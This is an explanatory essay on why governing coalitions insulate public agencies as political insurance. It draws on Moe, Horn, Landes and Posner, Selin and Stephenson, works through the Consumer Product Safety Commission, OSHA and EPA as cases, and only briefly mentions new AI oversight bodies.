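# Political insurance: why coalitions insulate agencies, why some are later undone, and what this implies for AI safety bodies

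## What is an insulated agency, and in what sense is it political insurance?

An insulated agency is a public body designed to be hard for later politicians to redirect, weaken or abolish. The standard example is the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System, which conducts monetary policy in the United States. Its seven members serve fourteen-year terms that expire at different times, and it does not depend on Congress for its yearly budget. "Political insurance" is one explanation of why people in power agree to such a design. They know that their opponents will govern some day, so they give up some control now in the hope that the agency will outlast their own majority. Legal scholars worked out a version of this idea to explain independent courts, and from the late 1980s Terry Moe, Murray Horn and others developed a parallel argument about agencies. Since 2023 the United States,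 Britain and the European Union have founded public bodies to test or supervise advanced AI, and the founders have had to decide how far to insulate them.

### A majority cannot own what it creates

A coalition, in this literature, is the set of politicians and organised interests who together have the votes to create an agency. Winning the vote lets them design the agency as they like but gives them no control over it afterwards. In Moe's phrase, quoted in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001), a winning group "does not own what it creates", because whoever next holds authority inherits the same legal right to remake it.

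A promise is hard to believe when whoever holds power later is free to break it. Economists call this a commitment problem. William Landes and Richard Posner gave an example from aviation in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975). In 1938 US airlines obtained a law from Congress that favoured monopoly pricing and kept new competitors out. The airlines could have sued for breach of a private contract, but they had no such remedy if Congress repealed the law. If the original vote was close, a few retirements or lost seats could be enough for repeal in the next session.

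Coalitions usually insulate an agency by creating it through a statute, an act of the legislature, rather than through executive action, an order of a president, minister or department. A new president can cancel an old order with another order, but cancelling a statute takes a second statute, which must get past every veto point, meaning every person or body whose agreement a change in the law requires. In the United States these include two chambers and the president, and committees and the filibuster add further obstacles. Moe argues in *Power and Political Institutions* that the original coalition therefore does not have to survive for the agency to last, because a weaker coalition, a different one, or a few legislators who come together for one vote can block repeal.

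Insulation works much less well where one majority controls both government and legislature. De Figueiredo reports Moe and Caldwell's argument that a parliamentary majority passes laws easily and so can easily repeal them.

Even in the United States, a statute mainly protects an agency's existence. A president who cannot abolish an agency may still appoint an opponent of the agency to lead it or delay its rules, and Congress may cut its budget. Insulation is the set of design features that make such interference harder, and it has to address each kind of interference separately.

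### Protecting the people who decide

Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, coded fifty structural features of 321 American federal agencies and bureaus, mostly from the statutes in force that year. Selin sorted the features along two dimensions. The first is limits on whom politicians may appoint to lead an agency and when they may remove its leaders. The second is limits on how far politicians may review the agency's decisions.

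Fixed terms protect an agency's officials by stopping a new government from treating an election as a reason to replace them all at once, especially when the terms are staggered, as at the Farm Credit Administration. A fixed term alone gives little protection, though. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is appointed for five years, but nothing in the statute stops a president from ending the appointment in the second year.

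Closing that gap requires removal protection, a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated reasons, typically inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The American version goes back to William Humphrey, a Federal Trade Commissioner whom President Franklin Roosevelt fired in 1933 after he refused to resign. In 1935 the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid such dismissals at an agency of that type. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three, reasoning that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president. The president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case, ruling five to four that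 Lisa Cook, one of its governors, could stay in office while the lower courts resolve the litigation, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

Party-balance rules restrict appointments rather than dismissals. No more than three members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board may belong to one party, and all must be respected experts without significant financial ties to the Energy Department or its contractors. Such rules keep a president from packing a board with loyalists, but they usually leave the president's party a bare majority. They also depend on removal protection, because a cap on one party's seats does not require anyone to fill the others. A president who may dismiss the opposition's members can therefore leave their seats empty. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still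 respond with a quorum, below which a board cannot act, or a supermajority rule, which would make at least one minority vote necessary. Either could also leave the agency unable to act.

Below the leadership, professional staffing makes it harder to run an agency through political loyalists. Civil service law protects most federal employees from dismissal without cause. Moe also argued, in de Figueiredo's summary, that professionals "will generally act to protect their own autonomy", so a coalition that fills an agency with engineers or economists gains defenders inside it. However, Selin found that agencies with exemptions from ordinary civil service rules tended to be more independent, even though the exemptions give managers more freedom to hire and fire. One likely reason is that Congress grants them to help agencies recruit rare specialists, whom politicians find hard to second-guess.

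### Protecting the decisions from review

A hostile appointee can change a great deal by reinterpreting a vague law. To prevent this, the coalition can write a detailed mandate that puts its aims, and often the steps for reaching them, into the statute. But legislators delegate because agency staff know more than they do. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) explains that tight instructions written in advance prevent an agency from using that knowledge, and that Congress rarely dictates the substance of decisions.

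A legislature can also weaken an agency without changing its statute, by no longer funding it. Landes and Posner give Prohibition as an example. Its supporters won a constitutional amendment, about the most durable form of law in the United States, but banning alcohol required a huge enforcement effort, and later Congresses would not pay for enough judges, prosecutors and customs inspectors. The ban became ineffective, and it was repealed in 1933, after thirteen years. A legislature can't weaken an agency this way if the agency's funding comes from outside the yearly budget, for instance from fees or an earmarked tax. The Federal Reserve has such funding, and Landes and Posner cite the taxes reserved for interstate highways and social security.

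Presidents influence agencies through the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office to which most agencies must send their budget requests, draft legislation and economically significant rules. If an agency is exempt from this review, the president loses an early look at its plans and a chance to change them. In 2013 the FAA bypassed the office for its budget and its communications with Congress. Some agencies may also sue without going through the Justice Department. How firm an exemption is depends on where it is written, because part of the review system rests on executive orders and the office's own circulars, which a president can revise without Congress.

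Court-like procedure slows interference and exposes it. An agency that decides cases through hearings has to build a record, and administrative law judges often preside. In 2013 the agency had little control over hiring these judges and almost none over firing them. Outside courts can also review the agency's decisions. Landes and Posner argue that legislators keep this check out of self-interest, because an agency eager to please the current Congress might otherwise depart from the bargain that created it. Court-like procedure now gives American agencies less legal protection than it once did. The trade commission's resemblance to a court helped to justify protecting its members in 1935, but in 2026 the justices counted its in-house hearings as executive power, which they treated as a reason for presidential control.

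Selin combined the features using a latent variable model, a statistical method that estimates an unobservable quantity, here independence, from several observable ones. The resulting scales have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

| Agency (law as of 2013) | Protection of the people | Protection of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.865 | 3.819 |
| NASA | 1.815 | −0.115 |
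| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.788 | 2.084 |
| Office of National Drug Control Policy | 0.282 | −0.733 |
| Office of Acquisition Policy | −0.792 | −0.556 |

NASA scores close to the Federal Reserve on how insulated its leaders are, because its statute requires specialised personnel and civilian appointees. Its decisions are less insulated, because the Secretary of Defense may review every one of them for conflict with military interests. The Office of Acquisition Policy, which writes the government's purchasing rules, has no statute of its own and scores low on both measures.

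Neither kind of protection can replace the other. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director, scored highest for protected decisions (4.025), but during Donald Trump's first term the Supreme Court allowed the president to dismiss that director. Once a president can choose the head, insulation from outside review protects whatever the new head decides. It is still useful, since Selin found that federal executives at agencies with protected decisions reported less White House influence.

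### Premium, insured event and payout

In insurance terms, the insured event is the coalition's loss of power, and the payout is whatever part of the agency's work survives under a hostile government. The premium is the direct control and some of the effectiveness that the coalition gives up while it still governs. The agency is less effective because rigid mandates and slow procedures hinder its supporters as well as its opponents.

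Insulation is worthwhile when *q* × *s* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the risk of losing power, *L* is the value that opponents would destroy in an unprotected agency, *s* is the share of that loss that insulation would prevent, and *c* is the premium. If a coalition has an even chance of losing power and insulation would prevent a third of the loss, it should accept a premium of up to a sixth of *L*. Electoral risk alone doesn't justify insulation, because a coalition that is certain to lose to moderates who would leave the agency alone has almost nothing to insure.

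The insurance analogy is weakest at *s*. A household with fire insurance knows roughly what it will receive, because a company has taken its premium and a court will enforce the contract. A coalition that insulates an agency gives up control and efficiency, but no one receives these as a premium or owes the coalition anything when it leaves office. What it gets back depends on later judges, officials and legislators who were never party to the deal.

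Worse, the opponents a coalition is insuring against may be able to remove the agency's protection. Moe's answer, described above, was to put that protection in a statute that many veto points make hard to repeal. This guards against a later Congress much better than against judges. Six Supreme Court justices ended the trade commissioners' removal protection, which Congress had never repealed.

Insulation differs from insurance in other ways too. People buy insurance voluntarily, whereas a coalition imposes its agency on everyone, and Moe stresses that those who lose the vote cannot walk away. They have to live with the clumsier agency, so they bear part of the premium. The agency also stays insulated after its founders return to office, when they may want control back.

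Legislators sometimes insulate agencies for reasons other than insurance. De Figueiredo notes one from the literature, which is that they may hand a decision to an autonomous body so that voters will blame somebody else for the result. An agency created for this reason could look much the same as one created as insurance.

### An idea from the study of courts

Landes and Posner argue that independent judges make laws last by enforcing the original bargains between legislators and interest groups, and that groups will offer more for a law that lasts. Independent judges can also strike these bargains down, but judges who obeyed the current Congress would be a greater threat to them. Suppose the dairy industry obtains a tax on margarine, and a year later the margarine producers make Congress a better offer. Repeal is slow and difficult, but obedient judges could achieve the same effect by refusing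 to enforce the tax.

Landes and Posner also calculate that, with an interest rate of 10 per cent and a 20 per cent chance in each period that judges nullify the law, a law lasting ten periods or more is worth between 2.8 and 2.9 times as much as a law lasting one period. For a law with no end date, the formula (1 − *p*)(1 + *i*) / (*i* + *p*) reproduces their result, where *p* is the chance of nullification and *i* is the interest rate. The advantage disappears only when *p* reaches 1 / (2 + *i*), or about 48 per cent at that interest rate. On these assumptions, even rather unreliable judges are better than judges who follow the current majority.

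Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994) objected that this theory does not explain who maintains the arrangement. Durable laws may benefit legislators as a group, but each legislator has reason to leave the work of protecting the courts to others. They also found that the theory fits the historical record poorly.

Ramseyer's *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994) shifted the emphasis from selling durable laws to the fear of losing office, and Tom Ginsburg developed the insurance argument at length in a 2003 book. On this view, politicians tolerate independent judges when they expect to need them in opposition, and a party that expects to govern indefinitely has much less reason to do so. Dixon and Ginsburg's *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (2017) distinguishes three things politicians may insure: their policies, their chance of returning to power, and their own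 safety from prosecution. Insulated agencies mostly insure policies.

Agencies are also easier to attack than courts. A legislature that cripples the courts hurts everyone who uses them, including its own supporters, and Landes and Posner thought this was why legislatures seldom do it. A specialised agency has fewer users, so crippling it hurts fewer people. Its members also serve limited terms, and Congress can influence it through its budget. Landes and Posner therefore called agencies the "dependent" judiciary.

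### Independence on paper and in practice

Selin's scores measure legal barriers, so an agency can be more or less independent in practice than its score indicates. Observers commonly class the Federal Communications Commission as independent, although its statute still contained no removal protection in 2013. Hundreds of statutory provisions still let Congress block agency action without passing a law, although the Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional decades ago. Agencies generally comply with these provisions to avoid conflict with the committees that oversee them.

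Strong barriers can also fail while the law stays the same. The Securities and Exchange Commission scored well above average on both of Selin's dimensions, yet its policy after the 2008 financial crisis reflected the president's preferences. Removal protection, too, stopped working before it lost its legal force. From the start of his second term, President Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials, arguing that the restrictions were unconstitutional. Members of at least eight agencies sued. District courts ordered the reinstatement of Gwynne Wilcox at the National Labor Relations Board and Rebecca Slaughter at the Federal Trade Commission, but the Supreme Court suspended both orders while the 1935 precedent was still formally in force.

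## Why would a winning coalition burden its own agency?

A coalition with the votes to create an agency could give it broad powers, a trusted head and few procedures to follow, but American regulators are seldom designed this way. Many work under rigid deadlines, must publish long lists of findings before they act, and face lawsuits from all sides. In a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, and again in 1990, Moe argued that hardly anyone involved in designing an agency is trying to make it work well. The winners want to protect it from their successors, the losers want to weaken it, and presidents want to command it.

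### From interest groups to awkward rules

Moe begins with organised groups, such as unions, trade associations and consumer organisations. He writes that "structural politics is interest group politics," a line quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 1989 chapter. On this account, legislators have little interest in controlling an agency's general policy, because the work takes time, is hard to do well, and means hearing from both sides in every dispute. They prefer to be able to step in on particular matters, and otherwise tend to supply the structures that groups ask for.

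A group that was certain to hold power forever still couldn't write a rule for every case, because the agency's staff would know things that it didn't. Moe thinks such a group would choose professionals, whose training makes them fairly predictable, and give them reasonable freedom. An agency designed well on technical grounds would look roughly the same.

No group in a democracy can be certain of staying in power, and its opponents may inherit whatever freedom it gives the agency. Suppose a law lets a regulator issue a safety rule once it judges the evidence good enough. A friendly head can use that freedom to wait for a better study, but a hostile one can wait indefinitely. A fixed deadline will sometimes force a friendly head to act on poor evidence, but the group may accept that because it can enforce the deadline in court against a hostile one.

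Moe argues that winners therefore support designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone", such as detailed mandates, professional staff and court-like procedure. He adds that they will resist political oversight, even though their own friends would do the overseeing at first, and will look for "a safe location in the scheme of government", away from officials who are likely to be hostile.

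This argument depends on early choices being hard to undo. Moe expects the fight over an agency's structure to last as long as the agency does, with opponents looking for chances to add restrictions and the winners defending what they have. But he writes that founding choices are "normally far more enduring" than later ones, which is why groups will give up so much to secure them.

### What opponents and presidents add

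Winners rarely have enough votes to ignore everyone else. In the autumn of 1972, a group of senators tried to create an agency that would argue for consumers before other federal regulators. They failed three times to end a filibuster, because just over a third of the votes was enough to keep it going. *Nixon and Big Business Block Consumer Bills* (Nader, 1972) describes White House aides working with lobbyists from Procter & Gamble and the grocery manufacturers to hold those votes. When a minority can block a bill, the bill's supporters may have to win over some opponents by agreeing to changes in the agency's structure.

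Moe argues that opponents will use this leverage to ask for an agency that performs badly. They want procedures that let them present evidence, appeal and delay. They want the agency to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences, which take time to prepare and give critics something to dispute. They also want politicians to be able to intervene in the agency, since those politicians may soon be their allies. The two sides therefore disagree about political access, but they may agree on formal procedure. The winners want it to hold the agency to its purpose if it becomes hostile to them, and the opponents want it to slow the agency while it is friendly to the winners.

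The public expects presidents to govern effectively, and presidents care about how history will judge them. Moe therefore expects them to be less open to special interests than legislators are, and to want a coherent executive branch under central direction. *Presidents and the Politics of Structure* (Moe and Wilson 1994) develops this part of the theory by treating the presidency as a powerful institution in its own right. A president will tend to prefer a single agency head to a commission and an agency inside a department to an independent one, and to want White House review of budgets and rules. Presidents can add some of these controls, without a vote in Congress, to whatever structure the legislative bargain produced.

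### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates household goods such as toys and appliances. It grew out of a temporary study body, the National Commission on Product Safety, which reported in 1970 that consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000. At a Senate hearing, Senator Frank Moss put the annual cost at more than $5.5 billion and endorsed the report's main proposal, an independent regulator.

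The Nixon administration wanted to give the new powers to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, a cabinet member. Congress refused, according to Pittle (2025), because it wanted to keep the agency free of improper political and commercial control. Consumer groups had good reason to agree, given what Nader was reporting about the White House that autumn. The House passed its version by 319 votes to 50 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 588*), and the bill became law in October.

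The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 contains most of the protections on Moe's list. Five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. That last protection held until 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed three commissioners. The president chose the chairman, who kept the post until his or her term as commissioner ended, so a new president could not immediately install another. Nobody with a financial stake in a company that made or sold consumer products could serve. Senior staff had to wait a year before working for a manufacturer the commission regulated.

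Other clauses limited White House control of information. The commission had to send Congress a copy of every budget request at the same time it sent the request to the president, and no official could require it to clear its testimony in advance. Consumers also gained a way to force the commission to act. Anyone could petition for a new safety rule, and the commission had 120 days to answer. If it refused or did nothing, the petitioner could go to court, where a judge could examine the evidence anew and order the commission to begin work on a rule.

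However, this right to sue covered only petitions filed more than three years after the Act passed. Congress also authorised operating money for just three years, rising from $55 million to $64 million, which gave the commission's critics an early chance to renegotiate its terms. An earlier Senate version would have moved the Food and Drug Administration's safety work into the new agency. Drug companies lobbied the House to leave it where it was, and the final Act excluded food, drugs and cosmetics, as well as tobacco and firearms.

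The rule-making procedure looks even more like the work of opponents. The commission first had to publish a notice that named the product and the danger and invited outsiders to offer to write the standard. Unless a suitable standard already existed, it had to accept at least one offer from a competent party that seemed likely to finish on time. The drafting period normally ended 150 days after the notice. Until then, the commission could not work on its own standard unless the outsiders were not making satisfactory progress or the only one drafting was a company that made or sold the product. That last exception looks like something consumer advocates would have demanded in return, although consumer groups could also offer to write standards.

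The commission then had to hear oral arguments and publish findings on the size of the risk, the number of products affected, the public's need for them, and the likely effect on their price and usefulness. It also had to consider how to limit the harm to competition. A court could uphold the rule only if substantial evidence supported these findings.

Six outside parties offered to write a standard for architectural glass, according to a CPSC press release, but the system produced few standards overall. The commission promised to start forty proceedings in 1975 alone and planned to issue 100 standards between 1977 and 1982. By 1978 it had issued three, according to Regulation's *Back-Door Rulemaking* (1984). Congress relaxed the drafting requirement that year, along with deadlines that the magazine calls unrealistic.

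Presidents kept some control too. The commission could use its own lawyers to seek an emergency order against an imminently dangerous product, but it needed the Attorney General's agreement for most other court action. Moe concludes that the whole structure "was a means of political attack and defense". The text of the Act fits that description well, although it does not record who asked for each clause.

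### Safety at work and the environment

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates hazards at work, came out of a different bargain between similar groups. Unions wanted the Labor Department to run the programme because they had more influence there than anywhere else in government. Business and the Nixon administration wanted a separate board to set the standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the Labor Department the power both to set standards and to inspect workplaces.

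Unions did not trust future labour secretaries to use these powers, so they also obtained what Moe calls "agency-forcing mechanisms", meaning rules that compel an agency to act. The secretary had to adopt existing industry consensus standards as law within two years, unless a standard would not improve safety. Workers could request an inspection in writing, and if the department found no reasonable grounds for one, it had to tell them so in writing. Unions would have needed these rules less if they had expected every secretary to be sympathetic. The rules also made OSHA easy to criticise, because in 1971 it adopted thousands of consensus standards at once, many of them trivial or out of date.

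Business lost the argument over the Labor Department but got the work divided up through compromise. Research went to an institute in a different department. Employers could appeal citations to a separate three-member commission, and states could run their own programmes with federal approval. Moe attributes this "ingeniously fragmented" arrangement to business. Each split gave employers another place to contest or slow enforcement.

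The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began with the president instead. In 1970 Nixon gathered pollution programmes from several departments into one agency through a reorganisation plan, which took effect because neither chamber of Congress voted it down. The president could dismiss the agency's single administrator, who reported directly to him rather than through a cabinet secretary. This structure is close to the central direction that Moe expects presidents to want.

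Environmental groups and their allies in Congress put their protections into the laws that the new agency would carry out. The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 required cuts of 90 per cent in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by the 1975 model year. They also let citizens sue the administrator for failing to perform a mandatory duty. The following year the White House budget office began coordinating reviews of environmental and safety rules before agencies issued them, and in practice the burden fell mostly on the EPA. Moe calls the result "a confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy". The administrator answered to the president, but the law set dates and targets for many of the agency's most important decisions, and the president could not change them alone.

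### How to tell protection from sabotage

Deadlines, hearings and lawsuits can protect the aims of an agency's founders or sabotage them, and either way they can look like red tape. One way to tell which a rule does is to imagine it applying to two commissions, one that shares the founders' aims and one that opposes them. A rule that protects those aims hinders the friendly commission somewhat but constrains the hostile one more. A rule that sabotages them slows the friendly commission and barely affects the hostile one, because a regulator that wants to do nothing doesn't mind obstacles to action.

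| Rule in the 1972 Act | Effect on a friendly commission | Effect on a hostile commission |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only for neglect or malfeasance | Secures its members' jobs | Delays the president's attempt to create one |
| Petitions that consumers can enforce in court | Takes away some control of its agenda | Can force it to start work on a rule |
| Thirty days' notice to a company before naming its product | Delays warnings | Matters little, since it would issue few warnings |
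| Outsiders write the first draft of a standard | Delays its own work | Gives it a reason to wait |
| Required findings, hearings and court review | Slow down new rules | Slow down the repeal of old rules |

The last row has no simple answer because the same procedure obstructs an agency that has issued no rules but protects one that has already issued many. To revoke a safety rule, the commission had to find that the rule was no longer reasonably necessary, hear objections and defend its decision in court. By this reasoning, OSHA's hasty adoption of thousands of standards was less foolish than it looked, because the standards took effect before opponents could contest them one by one.

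A rule's effect doesn't prove why somebody wanted it. In *Section 6(b)*, Adler (2021), then the commission's acting chairman, called the notice requirement, by then fifteen days, "worse than a gag order" and argued that delay can lead to deaths. Adler was replying to Alan Schoem, who denied that the rule was a gag order. The table lists the rule under sabotage, but a company has a legitimate interest in correcting a false report before it ruins a product's sales. To establish motive, a historian would need records from before the vote that show who proposed the clause and whose support depended on it.

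### How much do three cases prove?

Moe's three agencies come from one unusual period. ANSI's *Q&A with Robert S. Adler* (2022) places all of them in the "Consumer Decade" between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, when Congress and presidents created or strengthened an unprecedented number of regulators. Moe attributes their designs to shifts in political power that gave new players prominent roles. Groups that have long been outsiders have unusually strong reasons to think their influence will be brief. Clumsy agencies built by such groups fit the theory, but a fair test would also include agencies founded by groups that expected to remain powerful. The theory predicts that those agencies would be simpler. De Figueiredo makes a related criticism, that Moe treats political uncertainty as a constant when it varies greatly between groups and countries.

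A bigger problem is that Moe's theory can explain almost any awkward design once it exists, so very few designs would count against it. Consumer groups chose a location outside a cabinet department and unions chose one inside, yet both count as "a safe location". Moe can attribute features that protect the agency to the winners' fear of losing power, features that hurt it to concessions won by opponents, and features that centralise control to the president.

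The theory can be tested if it specifies in advance who will ask for what. It implies that a union expecting its allies to lose the next election will not campaign to give the labour secretary wide discretion, and that manufacturers will not campaign to give a hostile regulator's members secure terms. Evidence of either in letters or committee hearings would count heavily against the theory.

The protections also have competing explanations. The National Commission on Product Safety gave a public-interest reason, that the agency should be independent because it would have to take up controversial questions of safety and economics. Lawmakers wanted it to be "unfettered by political dictates, self-interested industry pressure or blind consumer zeal", a phrase quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Regulation of Consumer Product Safety* (2026). The words "blind consumer zeal" are awkward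 for Moe's account, because they suggest that Congress meant to insulate the agency partly from the consumer groups that supposedly won. Moe rejects the idea that "some abstract theory of good government" produced these designs, but the agency's independence alone can't settle the matter, because both accounts predict it.

Deadlines and procedures may also be meant to control an agency's own staff. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in the 1980s that legislators use procedure this way, whoever wins the next election. The 1990 chapter argues against this view, according to Wikisum's notes on it. De Figueiredo treats the two views as complementary, since a rule that constrains staff now also constrains the politicians who direct them later. A deadline in the Clean Air Amendments could therefore reflect distrust of the EPA's officials, of the president who appointed their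 head, or of both.

The public-interest account explains the rest of the 1972 Act less well. Someone concerned only with safety might want outside experts to help write standards, but would be unlikely to forbid the commission to work on its own version in the meantime, or to make consumers wait three years for the right to sue. Moe's cases are therefore better evidence of compromise than of insurance. The opponents' motive and opportunity are easy to see in 1972, but the winners' fear of losing power is mostly inferred from the kind of agency they built.

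### Does insulation defeat democracy?

Moe writes that a winning group must shield its agency from "the dangers of democracy". Often the danger is just that voters will elect someone else. Many American legal scholars have concluded that agencies should answer as far as possible to the president, the one official the whole country elects. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in 2001 that presidential control makes agencies more responsive to the national majority. On this view, insulation may have other benefits, but it always makes an agency less democratic.

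Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, disputes this while accepting the argument's assumptions. These are that agencies have no special expertise, that they ignore public opinion, and that the only aim is to match the wishes of the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. Stephenson finds that even then, some insulation brings policy closer to what that voter wants, because presidents usually stand to the left or right of the median voter. Defenders of presidential control reply that these differences cancel out over time. Stephenson accepts that they may, but points out that policy can match the median voter's wishes on average and still miss them under every president.

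In Stephenson's model, a president can move an agency's policy, but doing so takes time and political capital, and each further step takes more than the last. Presidents therefore move policy only part of the way toward what they want. If *p* is the policy the president wants, *b* is the policy the agency would choose alone, and β is the degree of insulation from 0 to 1, the resulting policy is (1 − β)*p* + β*b*.

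Suppose the median voter is at 0 on a left–right scale, presidents are equally likely to be at −10 or +10, and the agency is fixed at +10. Policy always misses the voter's position by 10 with either no insulation or complete insulation. With β at one half, policy is at +10 under a right-wing president and at 0 under a left-wing one, so the average miss falls to 5. The agency is no closer to the voter than the presidents are, but it reduces the average miss by offsetting presidents on the opposite side.

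Stephenson measures the voter's loss as the square of the distance between actual and desired policy, so that large misses count disproportionately. Minimising the expected loss gives the best level of insulation:

β = σ² / (σ² + *b*² + ρ²)

Here σ² is the variance of presidents' positions around the voter's, *b* is now the agency's initial distance from the voter, and ρ² is the variance of later shifts in the voter's own opinion. The best level is above zero unless presidents match the voter perfectly. It falls when the agency is more biased or opinion is less stable. In the example it is 100 / (100 + 100), or one half. If the voter's opinion also typically shifted by 10 after the agency's creation, the best level would drop to a third. Stephenson advises caution on issues where doubling the size of a miss at most doubles the harm.

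The model counters the claim that all insulation takes power away from the majority, but it is a weaker defence of the insulation that real coalitions choose. Stephenson asks what level would suit the median voter, whereas Moe's winners choose the structure to suit themselves. They want an agency biased towards their own side and as much protection for it as they can get, but in Stephenson's formula the level of protection that suits the median voter falls as the agency's bias grows. Nor does the model justify the weaknesses that opponents add. It describes an agency that resists a president's attempts to move it left or right, not one that needs most of a decade to issue three safety standards.

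## How do legislators make a promise outlast their majority?

Moe's account of insulated agencies begins with what organised groups demand, while Murray Horn, an economist who later headed New Zealand's Treasury, begins with the legislators who need those groups' support. In the introduction to *The Political Economy of Public Administration*, Horn (1995) asks why so many countries have adopted the usual ways of organising government, and kept them for so long, if they are as inefficient as critics think. He answers that they help legislators offer benefits that will last.

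Horn treats lawmaking as an exchange. Legislators want votes and campaign effort, and their supporters, whom Horn calls constituents, want a law that brings them benefits or reduces their costs. Legislators often receive this support at the next election, but the law's benefits may arrive over decades, when other people control the legislature. Horn calls the politicians who pass a law the enacting coalition, and those who hold power later the incumbent coalition. Hawke points out in *Binding successors*, a review of Horn's book, that much of the theory rests on this distinction.

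As in Landes and Posner's account of courts, supporters offer less for a law that they don't expect to last. Legislators therefore lose support when their successors are free to change the law, so they have a selfish reason to restrict that freedom.

### The price of a promise that may not last

Suppose a law gives a group a benefit worth 100 a year for ever, starting a year from now, and the group discounts future benefits at 5 per cent a year. If repeal is impossible, the law is worth 100 / 0.05, or 2,000, to the group today.

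Now suppose that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that a new majority repeals the law for good before that year's benefit arrives. The law has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one year, a 64 per cent chance of surviving two, and about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten. If *i* is the discount rate and *p* is the yearly chance of repeal, the present value is:

100 × (1 − *p*) / (*i* + *p*) = 80 / 0.25 = 320

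The risk of repeal has removed 84 per cent of the law's value. However sincere the legislators are, the group should not give more than 320 worth of votes and effort for it. The loss is even greater when the benefits are slow to arrive:

| Yearly chance of repeal | Value if benefits start in one year | Value if benefits start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 1,289 |
| 5% | 950 | 386 |
| 10% | 600 | 150 |
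| 20% | 320 | 28 |

Delaying a law's benefits from year one to year ten cuts its value by about a third if the law is permanent, but by more than nine-tenths if it has a 20 per cent risk of repeal each year. Protection is therefore most valuable for laws that impose costs early and bring benefits late. Cutting the annual risk from 20 to 5 per cent triples the value of a law whose benefits start in one year, and multiplies the value of a law whose benefits start in ten years by about fourteen.

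The example assumes that the risk stays the same every year, but a real law may be in most danger just after its opponents first win office. The example also does not show whether an agency's structure can lower the risk, which the political scientist David Lewis later tested on American agencies.

### Four costs that pull against each other

Economists use the term transaction costs for the costs of making a bargain and getting people to keep it. Horn thinks legislators face four of them.

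Reaching agreement takes time, and legislators who spend it refining one bill can't spend it on another. Johnson, in *Murray Horn Revisited*, puts this time in the same category as the effort that affected groups must later make to take part in administering the law. Hawke treats the two as separate categories.

Keeping administrators faithful brings what economists call agency costs. Legislators have to choose, monitor and correct officials, and they and their supporters bear the loss from whatever disobedience remains.

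Commitment costs arise because the law's supporters doubt it will last. Legislators either lose support as a result or give something up to make repeal harder.

The last cost comes from uncertainty about who will gain or lose from a law. A group that can't tell whether a law will help or hurt it has little reason to reward the legislators who pass it.

Legislators want the lowest total cost, but a measure that reduces one cost often raises another. A detailed statute takes longer to negotiate than a vague one, but it is harder to reinterpret, so its supporters are less likely to have to argue over its meaning for years.

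Delegating a policy to an independent body strengthens the commitment to it but weakens control over how it is carried out. If a department under a minister would deliver the full 100 a year, but with a 20 per cent yearly risk that a new government ends the policy, the arrangement is worth 320. An independent commission that cut the risk to 10 per cent would be worth 600 if its members were perfectly faithful. However, they may have aims of their own, and the rules that keep a hostile government from correcting them also restrain the coalition that appointed them. If their choices reduce the group's benefit by 30 a year, the commission is worth 420, still more than the department. If the loss is 50 a year, the commission is worth only 300, and the group should prefer the minister. The two arrangements are equally good when the loss is about 47 a year.

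Alt and North (1995), in their *Series editors' preface* to the book, likewise say that legislators have to protect the agency from later legislators while protecting themselves from the agency.

### Different organisations for different tasks

Horn expects legislators to choose different organisations for different tasks because the four costs vary from task to task. For regulation, they can choose among courts, independent commissions and executive agencies. A few companies with a lot at stake will attend hearings and hire lawyers, so legislators can leave many details to a commission and rely on the companies to defend themselves there. Millions of consumers who each gain a little won't defend their interests this way. If they also dislike risk, legislators will get little credit for any benefit the statute leaves undecided.

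Horn's reasoning supports self-regulation in an industry whose members can easily check on one another. Hawke thinks New Zealand's Advertising Standards Complaints Board fits this description. But telecommunications also has a small number of well-informed companies, and Hawke asks how long the public should wait for them to learn to manage their own affairs.

Horn expects tax-funded services to be run by a bureau, an ordinary department whose civil servants are hired by competitive examination and are hard to dismiss. Historians often explain these rules, which spread from the mid-nineteenth century, as a cure for corruption. Horn adds a motive based on commitment, since legislators who give up the power to hand out jobs also deny it to their successors. Secure careers and pensions can also reduce agency costs, because an official with years of seniority has more to lose from misconduct.

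Horn expects legislators to set up a state-owned enterprise when the government can sell what it produces. A board with some independence governs the enterprise, and fewer civil service rules apply. Its money comes mainly from customers, so it depends less on the yearly budget. Sales revenue also gives legislators a rough measure of how well the managers are doing, although a monopoly can earn good revenue while serving its customers badly. As support, Horn notes that different countries have tended to place state enterprises in the same industries.

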